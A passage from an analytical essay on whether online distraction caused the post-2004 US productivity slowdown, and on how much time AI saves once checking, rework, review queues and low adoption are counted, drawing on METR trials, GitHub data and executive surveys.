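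output without the slowdown = actual output × (1 + g)^q

Here g is the fall in quarterly productivity growth after 2004, and q is the number of quarters since then. For the whole economy, g is 0.324 percentage points and q is 43, counting from the end of 2004 to the third quarter of 2015. Without the slowdown, output would have been about 15% higher, which is $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 per American. Other versions of the calculation give between $2.4 trillion and $3.5 trillion, depending on the productivity series and how much of the economy it applies to.

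### How much time people would have to lose

If output would have been 15% higher without the slowdown, then the slowdown made it 13% lower (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.13). Suppose distraction alone caused this, and output falls in proportion to the time people lose. The average employee would then have to lose about an hour more of each eight-hour day in 2015 than in 2004. Online distraction probably affects office staff more than cooks or bricklayers. If it reached only the 40% of workers who spend their days at screens, each would have to lose 2.6 hours more per day.

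| What extra distraction would have to explain | Lost output | Daily loss if it affects everyone | Daily loss if it affects 40% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole slowdown, main estimate | 13% | 1 h 3 min | 2 h 36 min |
| The whole slowdown, lowest estimate | 12% | 56 min | 2 h 21 min |
| The whole slowdown, highest estimate | 16% | 1 h 18 min | 3 h 15 min |
| Only the gap below the 1974–94 growth rate | 2% | 11 min | 29 min |
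| Everything that using IT added from 1995 to 2012 | 9% | 45 min | 1 h 53 min |

The answer depends heavily on how fast productivity would have grown without distraction. The economist Robert Gordon regards the fast growth in the decade before 2005 as an aberration. If he is right, productivity growth should then have returned to its 1974–94 rate, and 11 more minutes of distraction a day would explain why it was even slower.

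Even if distraction explained the slowdown, it would not necessarily have cancelled the gains. Byrne and his colleagues estimate, using growth accounting, that businesses' use of IT raised output per hour by roughly 10% between 1995 and 2012. Distraction would have to take about 45 minutes a day from every worker, or nearly two hours from screen workers alone, to cancel that gain.

These figures assume that every minute of work is equally valuable. People often go online when they are tired or waiting for something, so they might have to lose more time than the table shows to reduce output by the same amount. A smaller loss would be enough if distraction also makes the rest of their work worse. The last column assumes that screen workers produce no more than other workers. If they made up 40% of workers but produced 55% of output, each would have to lose 1.9 hours, not 2.6, to explain the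 whole slowdown.

Most of the losses researchers have measured are smaller. Partly blocking social media gave people the equivalent of 12 more working minutes a day. The German students whose employer banned phones dialled fast enough to save about 47 minutes of an eight-hour day, but they completed only 3% more interviews, equivalent to about 14 minutes. These figures count all the time phones and social media took, including any that similar distractions already took in 2004. Microsoft's figures imply that people spend 84 minutes a day on messages, but much of that time is part of their job, and offices already relied on email in 2004.

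Nobody has added up the separate losses for a whole workforce, so any total involves guesswork. Suppose that by 2015 a screen worker lost 12 more minutes a day to entertainment than in 2004, 10 more to recovering from interruptions, and 10 more to messages that weren't worth reading. That is 32 minutes, or 6.7% of an eight-hour day. If 40% of workers lost this much and the others lost nothing, output would be 2.7% lower, which is about a fifth of the shortfall. Even twice that loss would leave more than half of the shortfall unexplained.

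Baum, in *IT Addicts Hold Key to Productivity Paradox*, uses the example of an employee who spends 5% of a 34.5-hour week, or about 20 minutes a day, on social media and personal email. If everyone did this and nobody had done it in 2004, it would explain a little under two-fifths of the productivity shortfall. Baum also argues that people may be even less productive than the statistics show, because they don't work all of their recorded hours. This is backwards, because output per recorded hour already includes the lost time. People who work fewer hours than recorded must produce more per hour worked than the statistics show.

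### A loss that would have to keep growing

A constant amount of distraction lowers output but can't keep growth slow year after year. Distraction would have had to take about six minutes more out of everyone's day each year than the year before to keep growth slow from 2004 to 2015. After twenty years of equally slow growth, the loss would have to reach about 1.8 hours a day for everyone, or 4.6 hours if it affected only screen workers.

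In a footnote, Syverson calls it a "very speculative" possibility that people began spending more of their working time on social networks after 2004, and notes that this time would have to keep increasing to explain slower growth. The evidence for such an increase is weak. In Mark's measurements, the time people spent on one screen stopped falling in about 2016.

Nixon's idea of a lasting loss might solve the problem, because people's concentration could keep weakening even if interruptions did not increase. But attention seems to recover within two weeks when people give up mobile internet, and the Chinese study of students' phones implies that a loss carried into working life would slow growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. In Rachel's model, entertainment reduces research and permanently slows growth, but the slowdown starts with television, before the internet.

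### Published totals for the cost of interruptions

Some published estimates are much larger. The best known comes from Basex, a research firm that advised companies on IT. Spira and Feintuch (2005), in *The Cost of Not Paying Attention*, put the cost of interruptions to the United States at $588 billion a year. The trade press reported how they reached this figure. According to Lager (2005), in *Distractions Cost Businesses Billions*, 56 million knowledge workers lose 2.1 hours a day each. In KMWorld's *The high cost of interruptions*, Spira values a total of 28 billion lost hours at $21 each. The figures fit together if people work 238 days a year:

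2.1 hours × 56 million workers × 238 days ≈ 28 billion hours

28 billion hours × $21 = $588 billion

The multiplication is correct, but the 2.1-hour figure is doubtful. HR Reporter's *Interruptions steal up to two hours of each work day* explains that it comes from a study of 1,000 office workers. Lager presents it as the most time the average worker can lose to interruptions, not as a typical loss. It includes the time people need to refocus, which is hard to estimate from memory. Basex's categories of interruption also include taking a walk, listening to music and worrying about a future event. Spira says that helping a colleague with a business question shouldn't count as an unnecessary interruption, but it is hard to separate necessary questions from unnecessary ones.

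The knowledge workers in Basex's estimate made up roughly 40% of American workers, so if they really lost 28% of their day, distraction wasted about 11% of all working time, close to the 13% it would need to explain. But Basex published the figure in September 2005, when the slowdown had barely begun. If people were already losing 2.1 hours a day by then, they must have lost most of that time during the years of fast growth too, so distraction could have caused the slowdown only if it increased after 2004.

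Basex's cost estimates did rise. *Study* (Boulton, 2008) reports that Basex used the same calculation in December 2007, but *Information Overload Costs U.S. $900B* (Needle, 2008) gives its estimate for 2008 as $900 billion. The estimate for 2010 was $997 billion, and *Information Overload* (Spira, 2014) counts 78.6 million knowledge workers. An article in the magazine Baseline says that each of them lost 15% to 25% of the day, less than the 28% in 2005. If they lost 20% of a 7.5-hour day for 238 days a year, the total would again be 28 billion hours. The cost would then have risen only because Basex put a higher price on each hour, so the increase would not be evidence that people were losing more time.

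Others have extended the estimate without measuring anything new. In IT Business Edge's *Understanding the Real Dollar and Morale Costs of Interruptions*, a time-management consultant increases the $588 billion by 7% a year to get more than $1 trillion for 2015. CBS News' *Information Overload Is Nothing New* raises the better question of whether people had begun wasting more time or were wasting the same amount of time with newer technology.

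More recent totals differ so much that they must be measuring different things. Economist Impact estimated in 2023 that distractions cost the United States $468 billion a year, less than half of Basex's figure for 2010. Dropbox, which sells software for office work and worked with Economist Impact on the study, says better focus could add nearly $1.4 trillion to the American economy. Fortune (2024) reports the software company Atlassian's estimate of 25 billion wasted hours a year. That estimate rests on a survey in which 93% of executives said their teams could do the same work in half the time. They may be right about how companies organise work, but their answers don't show how much time anyone loses to the internet.

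### Time spent reorganising

Productivity could also have grown slowly because companies were still learning to use the internet. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David made the same argument about computers, comparing them with electric motors. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!), electric light bulbs were available by 1879, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900.

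Owners also gained little at first from the motors they did install. History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* explains that a steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one large engine. Many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came 30 or 40 years later, when a new generation of managers gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order materials passed through them.

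*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) turns this history into a model. Suppose a company has 100 employees and makes 100 units a year. Ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around new software, so it makes only 90 units. Its measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics count the ten employees' hours but not the new methods they create. The next year, all 100 employees return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, although the new methods have raised output per employee by only 15% from its original level. On a graph, the error in measured productivity growth first dips below zero and then rises above it, like a J.

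The researchers estimate this hidden investment from share prices. If a firm buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, they treat the other $2 million as the value of things like training and new procedures. This is reasonable if investors value firms accurately, but a share price can also rise because a firm has gained a monopoly or investors are too optimistic.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in a later version that, after this correction, TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap therefore widened by about 4% in thirteen years, which adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. That is much less than the fall in productivity growth after 2004. The correction also raises growth before 2004, so it explains less than 0.3 points of the slowdown. The original paper claims only that these delays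 may explain part of the slowdown.

In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* (2025), Brynjolfsson told the economist Paul Krugman that he still thinks reorganisation matters a great deal. Krugman was less sure, because the offices in Dilbert cartoons from the early 1990s looked much like offices decades later. Brynjolfsson replied that many of the changes were not visible, and that online shopping took 25 to 30 years to overtake traditional shopping in many areas.

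An hour spent learning a new system and an hour spent on social media have the same immediate effect on measured productivity, but only the learning should raise it later. If productivity rises sharply once companies have reorganised, some of what looked like waste was investment.

### Benefits that GDP leaves out

The gains may also have occurred without appearing in the statistics. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, values things at the price people pay, so it leaves out most of what users get from free services such as Wikipedia and search engines. Brynjolfsson told Krugman that digital technology creates trillions of dollars of consumer surplus, the difference between what people would be willing to pay for something and what they do pay.

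Researchers can measure this benefit by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service, then paying some of them to do so. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers found that the median Facebook user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month. People valued search engines and email far more highly. Such answers may overstate the benefit of a habit, since the Facebook users in the deactivation experiment were slightly happier without Facebook. They also measure a service's total value, which for email and search engines includes benefits people already had in 2004.

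Syverson doubts that free services can account for the missing output, because GDP has always left out consumer surplus. To explain the gap, free services would need to have added $8,400 in consumer surplus per person since 2004, and he gives four reasons to think they did not.

- Productivity slowed in 29 of the 30 countries for which he could compare the two periods, and it did not slow more in those with more broadband or larger IT industries.
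- Most estimates of the internet's consumer surplus are no more than a few per cent of the missing $2.7 trillion. The largest uses the time people spend online. He values all 10.8 hours of an average person's daily leisure at the after-tax wage, adds their income, and attributes 3% of the total to the internet. After he subtracts the benefit people already had in 2004, this comes to $842 billion, less than a third of the gap.
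- The industries that make and supply digital technology produced only 7.7% of GDP in 2004. To fill the gap, their real output would have to have grown to 4.8 times its 2004 level by 2015, when official figures show growth of 64%.
- If companies had paid workers to make things and then given them away, the country's measured income should have exceeded its measured output. It did, but this began in 1998, during the fast years, and the extra income went to profits rather than wages.

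The time-based estimate is the most likely to be too low, because its 3% comes from research using 2005 data, before people had smartphones. But even with generous assumptions about the value of leisure, the share would have to be nearly three times as high to fill the gap. Bridgman (2020), in *Is Productivity on Vacation?*, also concludes that digital goods in the home are not a major cause of the slowdown. Brynjolfsson himself now thinks that uncounted benefits may not be the largest part of the explanation.

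Free services could still be valuable to the people who use them. If an employee spends twenty paid minutes watching videos, her employer loses that work time, but she gets some enjoyment that GDP doesn't count. The loss to society can therefore be smaller than the loss in productivity.

### The end of IT's easy gains

John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, has a simpler explanation. He thinks businesses had already taken the easiest gains from IT by the mid-2000s. A shop that replaces its paper stock records with a computer system may cut its costs by 5%, but it can't repeat that saving the next year. Gordon similarly sees the fast decade as a one-time event. Brynjolfsson told Krugman that company-wide systems for managing supplies and customers contributed even more than the internet to the growth of the 1990s. Much of the growth that disappeared may therefore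 not have come from the internet.

This explanation fits the timing well and doesn't require hidden costs, but it describes the end of the gains without fully explaining it. Companies could have found more new uses for IT after 2004, and "low-hanging fruit" (Fernald's phrase) doesn't explain why they found so few.

### Schooling, ageing and services

Dietrich Vollrath's book *Fully Grown* attributes most of the slowdown to changes that have little to do with technology. Clancy, in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, summarises the calculation. Growth in American GDP per person fell from 2.25% a year in the second half of the twentieth century to 1% in the first twenty years of this one. Vollrath divides the fall of 1.25 percentage points like this:

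| Cause | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Slower growth in human capital | 0.80 |
| Spending moved from goods to services | 0.20 |
| Workers and firms changed places less often | 0.15 |
| People moved to other areas less often | 0.10 |

Human capital here includes the number of workers and their hours, as well as their schooling and experience. Americans had fewer children starting in the 1970s, so workers later made up a smaller share of the population. Schooling also stopped rising the way it had in earlier generations.

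The shift to services can slow overall productivity growth even if growth doesn't slow in any industry. Suppose TFP grows by 2% a year in goods and 0.5% in services. Overall TFP growth is 1.4% if people spend 60% of their money on goods, but 1.1% if they spend 40%. Productivity is hard to raise in many services because customers are paying for someone's attention. A nursery, for example, can't double the number of children each worker looks after without giving each child less care.

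Vollrath's figures account for the entire fall in growth per person, but they don't rule out distraction. A smaller share of people in work and shorter hours lower GDP per person without directly lowering output per hour, so much of the 0.80 points can't explain the gap that Syverson calculates. Distraction could also be part of what Vollrath's categories measure. If office workers in service industries became more distracted, their lost output would appear as slow TFP growth in services.

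In *Why Is Productivity Slowing Down?*, Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on output per hour in five rich countries. They attribute the slowdown to several causes, including slower growth in capital per worker, slower growth in trade, uncounted output, and resources moving less readily to the most productive firms. In the 2020 version, Goldin and colleagues estimated the slowdown at 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points a year and found that no single cause explained it. Given these other causes, distraction need not account for anything close to the full 13%.

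### Timing, countries and industries

The productivity slowdown began in about 2005, but Apple did not release the iPhone until 2007, so smartphones cannot have started it. They could have helped prolong it, since worldwide shipments rose roughly tenfold over the decade to 2017, according to Nixon. Office workers had email and the web in 2005, but they had already had them for much of the previous decade, when productivity grew quickly.

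The slowdown was also widespread. In Syverson's sample of 30 countries, productivity growth slowed in every country except Spain, and the average fell from 2.58% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.38% in 2005–14. In his 2022 slides, *The Productivity J-Curve*, he counted slowdowns in 27 of 32 countries. This pattern is consistent with distraction, since people went online in all of these places, but it is equally consistent with any other cause the countries shared.

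If the internet had caused the slowdown in productivity growth, countries that used it more should have slowed more. Syverson compared 25 countries by the share of households with broadband in 2007 and found no relationship. Cardarelli and Lusinyan found the same for American states, using other measures of IT. These results count against distraction as the main cause, but Syverson's test is not very precise. Within its margin of error, a country with 50 percentage points more broadband coverage could have slowed by an extra 0.8 percentage points a year. Household broadband is also a rough measure of how people behave at work.

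The result is weaker evidence against the claim that losses cancelled the internet's gains. Like the null result of Stanley and his co-authors, it is consistent with both large gains cancelled by equally large losses and almost no gains at all. But for the internet to have caused the slowdown, the losses would have to be much larger than the gains, and the result makes that less likely.

Exhausted gains from IT explain the differences between industries better than distraction does. Baum quotes Fernald's finding that the slowdown in TFP was "concentrated in industries that produce IT or that use IT intensively". Employees in those industries presumably had more opportunities to be distracted, but the industries that used IT most had also gained most from it, so their productivity growth could fall furthest when the easy gains ran out. An earlier version of the review by Goldin, Koutroumpis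 and colleagues (2020) found that much of the slowdown came from industries that had benefited greatly from IT in the previous period. Manufacturing accounted for the largest share, and many of its employees work on production lines, where they have fewer chances to browse the web than people in offices.

### Cancelled, reduced and missed gains

The costs almost certainly did not cancel the internet's gains completely. Screen workers would have had to lose nearly two hours a day more than before to cancel the gains from IT between 1995 and 2012, and the measured losses are far smaller. The gains from the internet alone were smaller than those from IT as a whole, so less distraction would have canceled them. But Norwegian firms produced more after broadband arrived, despite any time their employees wasted on it.

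Distraction and friction probably did reduce the gains. If screen workers lost 32 minutes a day, which is a guess, distraction would have offset a little over a quarter of what the use of IT added. Baum's figure of 5% for everyone would have offset about half. Neither figure is a measurement, and both leave out any time people were already losing to IT in 2004. They show that distraction could have caused large losses without being the main reason for slow growth.

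We can't infer from the slowdown how large the missed gains could be, so the evidence for them has to come from particular workplaces. The Roman judges finished their cases about 12% sooner just by changing the order in which they took them. If many offices could make similar improvements in how they handle messages and projects, the missed gain could be larger than everything people lose to social media at work. But no one has tested such changes in enough companies to estimate what they would add to a country's output.

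## What AI saves and what checking takes back

Many of the internet's costs fall on people who are trying to do something else, such as the accountant whose invoices a message interrupts. AI adds a cost inside the task itself, because somebody usually has to check whether its work is correct and usable. The time it saves on a task is

net saving = time by hand − (prompting + checking + chance of rework × rework time)

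Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a market report by hand. With AI, she spends 5 minutes on instructions and 20 on checking the draft, and one draft in four needs another 40 minutes of correction. The report takes her an average of 5 + 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 35 minutes, so she saves 25 minutes. If she doesn't know the industry, she needs 30 minutes to check the draft, and 60% of drafts need correction. The average is then 5 + 30 + 0.6 × 40 = 59 minutes, so she saves 1 minute.

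The AI writes each draft within seconds, so a faster AI would make almost no difference. Even if the AI never made mistakes, she would still spend 25 minutes on the first report if she kept checking it, so she would finish 2.4 times as fast as by hand. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates a similar limit for GPT-5 on GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on tasks from professional jobs. If a person reviews everything the model produces, the work can go at most 3.6 times as fast.

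The formula leaves out mistakes that nobody finds. Lijo argues that a figure for time saved means little without a figure for the extra errors that get through, and combines the two into a break-even cost. If the analyst saves 20 minutes a report by not checking, but one more report in ten goes out with a serious error, she saves 200 minutes for each extra error. Skipping the check makes sense only if an extra error does less than 200 minutes' worth of harm. Lijo mentions an experiment in which consultants used AI on a task it was bad at. They finished sooner but were wrong more often, so measuring only their time would have shown a gain. Rework can also fall on somebody else, as when employees pass workslop to their colleagues.

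### Why checking has no obvious end

Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, describes the "verification burden" in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026). People generally know when something they are writing is good enough, but when they check something, they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error would be or what it would look like, so they can't easily tell when to stop. They have to correct any mistake they find and then check again, and if they find none, they may feel that they have wasted their time.

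Feigh compares this to airport security, where inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that nothing is there. People who check a very reliable AI may become careless in the same way. She also cites a study in which AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, where they needed the most help.

In principle, a worker should stop checking a draft when more checking would take longer than the time it would save. Suppose every ten minutes of checking finds half of the remaining errors, and an error that gets through wastes 500 minutes. If the AI makes a mistake in 16% of drafts, the first ten minutes of checking cut the risk to 8%, which saves 40 minutes on average. The next ten cut it to 4%, which saves 20. Another ten would save only ten, so she may as well stop. With an AI that makes a mistake in 8% of drafts,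 she would stop after ten minutes, and at 4% she wouldn't check at all. In all three cases, 4% of drafts go out with a mistake.

Lijo's model of checking gives the same pattern. Until AI becomes so good that nobody needs to check it, improvements save time but don't reduce the number of errors that get through. In the example, each halving of the AI's error rate saves ten minutes of checking per draft. But the worker has to know the error rate to decide how long to check, and usually she can only guess. If she thinks it is 4% when it is 16%, she spends 20 fewer minutes checking each draft, but the extra errors she lets through waste 60 minutes on average.

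Feigh says the research shows no universal "tax" in which checking takes back a fixed share of what AI saves. A fixed share would be surprising, because an analyst can check a sum far more quickly than a forecast, and some programs come with tests that find many of the mistakes automatically.

### Trials that time people at work

Early trials of AI found large savings. *The Checking Problem* (2026) cites one in which people completed professional writing tasks in 40% less time and wrote better, and another in which programmers with an AI assistant finished an exercise 55.8% faster. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) adds three field experiments in which 4,867 software developers completed about 26% more tasks. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a 14–15% productivity gain among customer-support staff, and 34% among novices.

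*The Checking Problem* objects that none of the studies it reviews measured how long checking took. This objection is partly unfair, because a trial that times a whole task includes any checking the worker does before finishing. But such a trial leaves out reviews by colleagues and repairs needed months later. For example, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that programmers with an AI agent finished tasks faster at first but produced worse code, which slowed their later work.

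METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a more realistic trial in 2025. It asked 16 experienced developers to list tasks of an hour or two from software projects they already worked on, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each of the 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to make them 20–24% faster, and according to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), they still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

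*The Novelty Bottleneck* explains the slowdown much as the formula would, by pointing to how much of the projects was new to the AI. Explaining the tasks and checking the answers therefore took more time than the AI saved. The developers used tools from early 2025, so the 19% is now mainly of historical interest. Their mistaken belief still matters because many estimates of AI's savings come from workers' own impressions, including the 11 hours a week in the survey that Newport discusses.

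METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the same developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster. The margins of error run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the first group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the second, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

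METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants left some tasks out of the study for the same reason, and one said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task took, because they did other work while they waited.

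The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. But developers' reluctance to work without AI is weaker evidence that it speeds them up than it seems, because people can also like a tool that makes work less tedious. Developers in METR's first group believed AI had made them faster when it had not.

Some AI-assisted work is also worth less than the time it would have taken by hand. A May 2026 survey by METR (2026) asked about speed separately from value to respondents or their teams. If AI helps a developer build a chart in one hour instead of ten, she saves nine hours. But if nobody would have paid for ten hours of work on the chart, her employer gains much less than nine hours of her time.

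### Trials with newer models

AI has continued to improve since those trials. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, or further training, an AI model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

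This pilot compared two AI models with each other, not with unaided work, so it can't show the total saving from AI. The task also suited AI because anyone can measure how fast a script runs. A lawyer who asks AI to improve a contract has no such quick test and might gain much less from the newer model.

Other trials from 2026 suggest that the time saved depends on who does the work. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* asked people to make a series of design changes to a social media app. Product managers saved time on the simpler changes, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex one. A designer can probably make a simple change herself about as quickly as she can describe it to an AI. A manager would take longer to make it by hand, but may struggle to judge or correct a complicated design.

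In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers at a company tried an AI agent on two separate days. It didn't measurably help them complete more tasks, work faster or produce software that worked better. The agent did worst on the tasks most like those in the researchers' previous, tidier tests. Inexperience was part of the reason for the poor results. By the second day, code written with the agent was closer in quality and readability to code written without it, but it still worked less well.

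Even the strongest models leave people with work to do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for its employees. An employer could still save time by correcting a model's draft, but for this kind of work the chance of rework in the formula is not yet close to zero.

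### When faster tasks make longer queues

A few bad drafts can cause long delays even if AI saves time on average. Suppose a specialist receives one insurance claim an hour for ten hours. By hand, each claim takes her exactly 60 minutes, so she finishes it just as the next one arrives. With AI, nine of the claims take 30 minutes each, but the AI's draft for the other contains a mistake, and that claim takes her four and a half hours. She now works for 9 hours, an average of 54 minutes per claim. But if the slow claim is the third to arrive, the seven customers after it wait a combined 14 hours before she starts on their claims. The average time from a claim's arrival to a decision rises from 60 minutes to 138.

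Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, analyse this effect with a standard formula from queueing theory. If tasks arrive at random,

average wait = tasks per hour × average of (hours per task)² ÷ (2 × share of time the team is free)

The formula squares the length of each task, so the claim that took four and a half hours adds as much to the average as 81 half-hour claims.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes an average of 60 minutes by hand, and the time varies little. With AI, a person spends 30 minutes reviewing every draft, and 15% of drafts later come back with mistakes that take over two hours to fix. The average with AI is 51 minutes. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives these results:

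| Average minutes per task | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for someone to start | 33 | 42 |
| Working on the task | 60 | 51 |
| Total | 93 | 93 |

The team saves nine minutes on each task, but waiting time increases by nine minutes, so the whole process takes about as long as before. It would become much slower, as in the insurance example, only if the worst repairs took longer or AI saved less time on the average task.

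In this example, AI shortens the wait when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive each hour, because saving even a little work matters a lot when the team has hardly any free time. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the average wait falls from almost five hours to just over three. At 1.1 tasks an hour, the team can't keep up by hand and the queue grows indefinitely, but it can keep up if it uses AI for more than about 61% of the tasks.

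AI can rescue an overloaded team in this way only if review and expected rework take less time than doing the task by hand. The analyst's formula requires the same for a positive net saving, except that Bartolucci and Vivo assume prompting takes no time.

In the model, people also check less when they are busy, because every minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays all the drafts behind it. In one simulation, reviewers at first check any draft with at least an 11% chance of containing an error. When the queue gets longer, they check only those with at least a 33% chance, even though risky drafts have become more common.

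This is a theoretical result, and Bartolucci and Vivo chose the numbers to illustrate it. Longer waits also don't necessarily mean lower productivity. The insurance specialist settles ten claims in nine hours of work, so if she can use the spare hour, her output per hour rises by 11%. Her customers wait longer, as people in the Italian courts did when judges juggled cases. Much of their loss would be missing from the productivity statistics that include her gain.

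### From writing code to releasing software

Software provides the best evidence of what happens after a task is finished, because developers leave records at each stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

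| Increase after adopting all the AI tools, up to autonomous agents | |
|---|---|
| Saved changes to code | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Released versions | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues think that people slow the later stages, since someone still has to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, a low value that means one can't easily replace the other. In a simple one-stage model where code and human effort start out equally important, doubling the code would raise finished output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

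The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so because they were about to start a lot of work. The researchers reduced this problem by matching people who had been equally active, and they ran the same comparison on non-AI tools as a check. The 30% may understate the gain if each release now contains more. But Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, where they estimated use of new apps from ratings or downloads. Developers were publishing more apps overall, yet total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not increased in any of the four, so some of the extra software may be worth little.

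Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found an even larger gap between code written and work finished. Using code, task lists, calendars and other records from 718 firms, they compared firms that adopted AI earlier with those that adopted it later or not at all. After a firm adopted AI agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more sets of changes for review. The number of tasks they finished rose by too little to distinguish from chance, and the results rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks do not seem to have become larger either.

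Review was the bottleneck. It took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions. *Augmentation with Dilution* (2026) reports a similar but modest change in open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. Agents increased the depth of review there by 5.3%.

Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment, so firms didn't make a large hidden gain by producing the same software with far fewer people. However, the estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a fall in their employment of up to 13.8%.

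### What executives and national statistics report

Across the wider economy, most firms report no productivity gain from AI so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected productivity over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year. American executives expected a three-year gain of 2.25%.

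An executive could easily overlook a gain of half a per cent among everything else that affects a firm's results, so some firms that reported "no effect" may have had a small one. The survey also defines productivity as sales per employee, which may not rise if AI lets a firm do the same work more cheaply but competition forces it to cut its prices. The executives' forecasts are less reliable than their reports about the past, but they know what their firms are planning.

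Yotzov and colleagues also cite Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment up to 2024, for individual workers or whole workplaces. Official records of pay and jobs don't rely on workers' estimates of their own speed, which METR's developers got wrong. But pay is an indirect measure of productivity, because an employer may keep the gain or employees may use it to make their days easier. The results also come from before AI agents were widely used.

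American productivity has recently grown quickly. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.2% over the three months, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The first estimate was an annual rate of 3.6%. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, up from the first estimate of 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

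Growth of 2.4% is well above the 1.5% a year of the 2010s, though still below the pace of 1995 to 2004. That figure can't show how much AI contributed, because quarterly figures vary a lot and output per hour can rise for a while when demand is strong and firms are slow to hire. Reuters reports that American employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month that quarter, while the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. The gains were also uneven. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturing productivity fell at an annual rate of 0.5%.

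Part of the recent growth in output comes from building data centres for AI rather than from using AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that this construction has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He describes the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large".

### Why firms gain less than the trials suggest

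A simple calculation connects savings on tasks with gains for a firm:

gain for the firm ≈ share of work done with AI × net saving as a share of time by hand

If employees use AI for 5% of their work and save 25 minutes in every 60, as the analyst did on her first report, the firm gains about 2%. If they save only 1 minute in 60, it gains less than 0.1%. The gain would also be less than 0.1% if they saved 25 minutes in 60 but used AI for only 0.2% of their work. Figures for a whole firm or country therefore can't show whether a small gain means that AI saves little time or that people rarely use it.

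Low use probably explains much of what the executives reported. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if it let them do two hours of work in that time, they would gain only half an hour, or about 1.25% of a 40-hour week. Their staff may use it more or less than they do. Estimates of adoption also vary with the question asked. Yotzov and colleagues cite an American government survey in which only 18% of businesses used AI in December 2025.

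Disagreements about use and savings also explain why economists' forecasts differ so much. Yotzov and colleagues cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years, while Briggs and Kodnani think generative AI alone could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. By the second estimate, AI would add more within six months than Acemoglu expects in a decade, although TFP and labour productivity are slightly different measures.

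Delay is another possible reason, since firms may still be paying for reorganisation that will raise output later, as in the J-curve. The robotics developers improved between their two days with the agent, a small example of people learning to use it. If delay is the main reason, output per hour should rise even if AI stops improving. Employees may also be keeping the saved time as leisure. In the Bank of Korea survey, Suh and Oh found that larger time savings were not associated with higher output, even among people who had saved some time.

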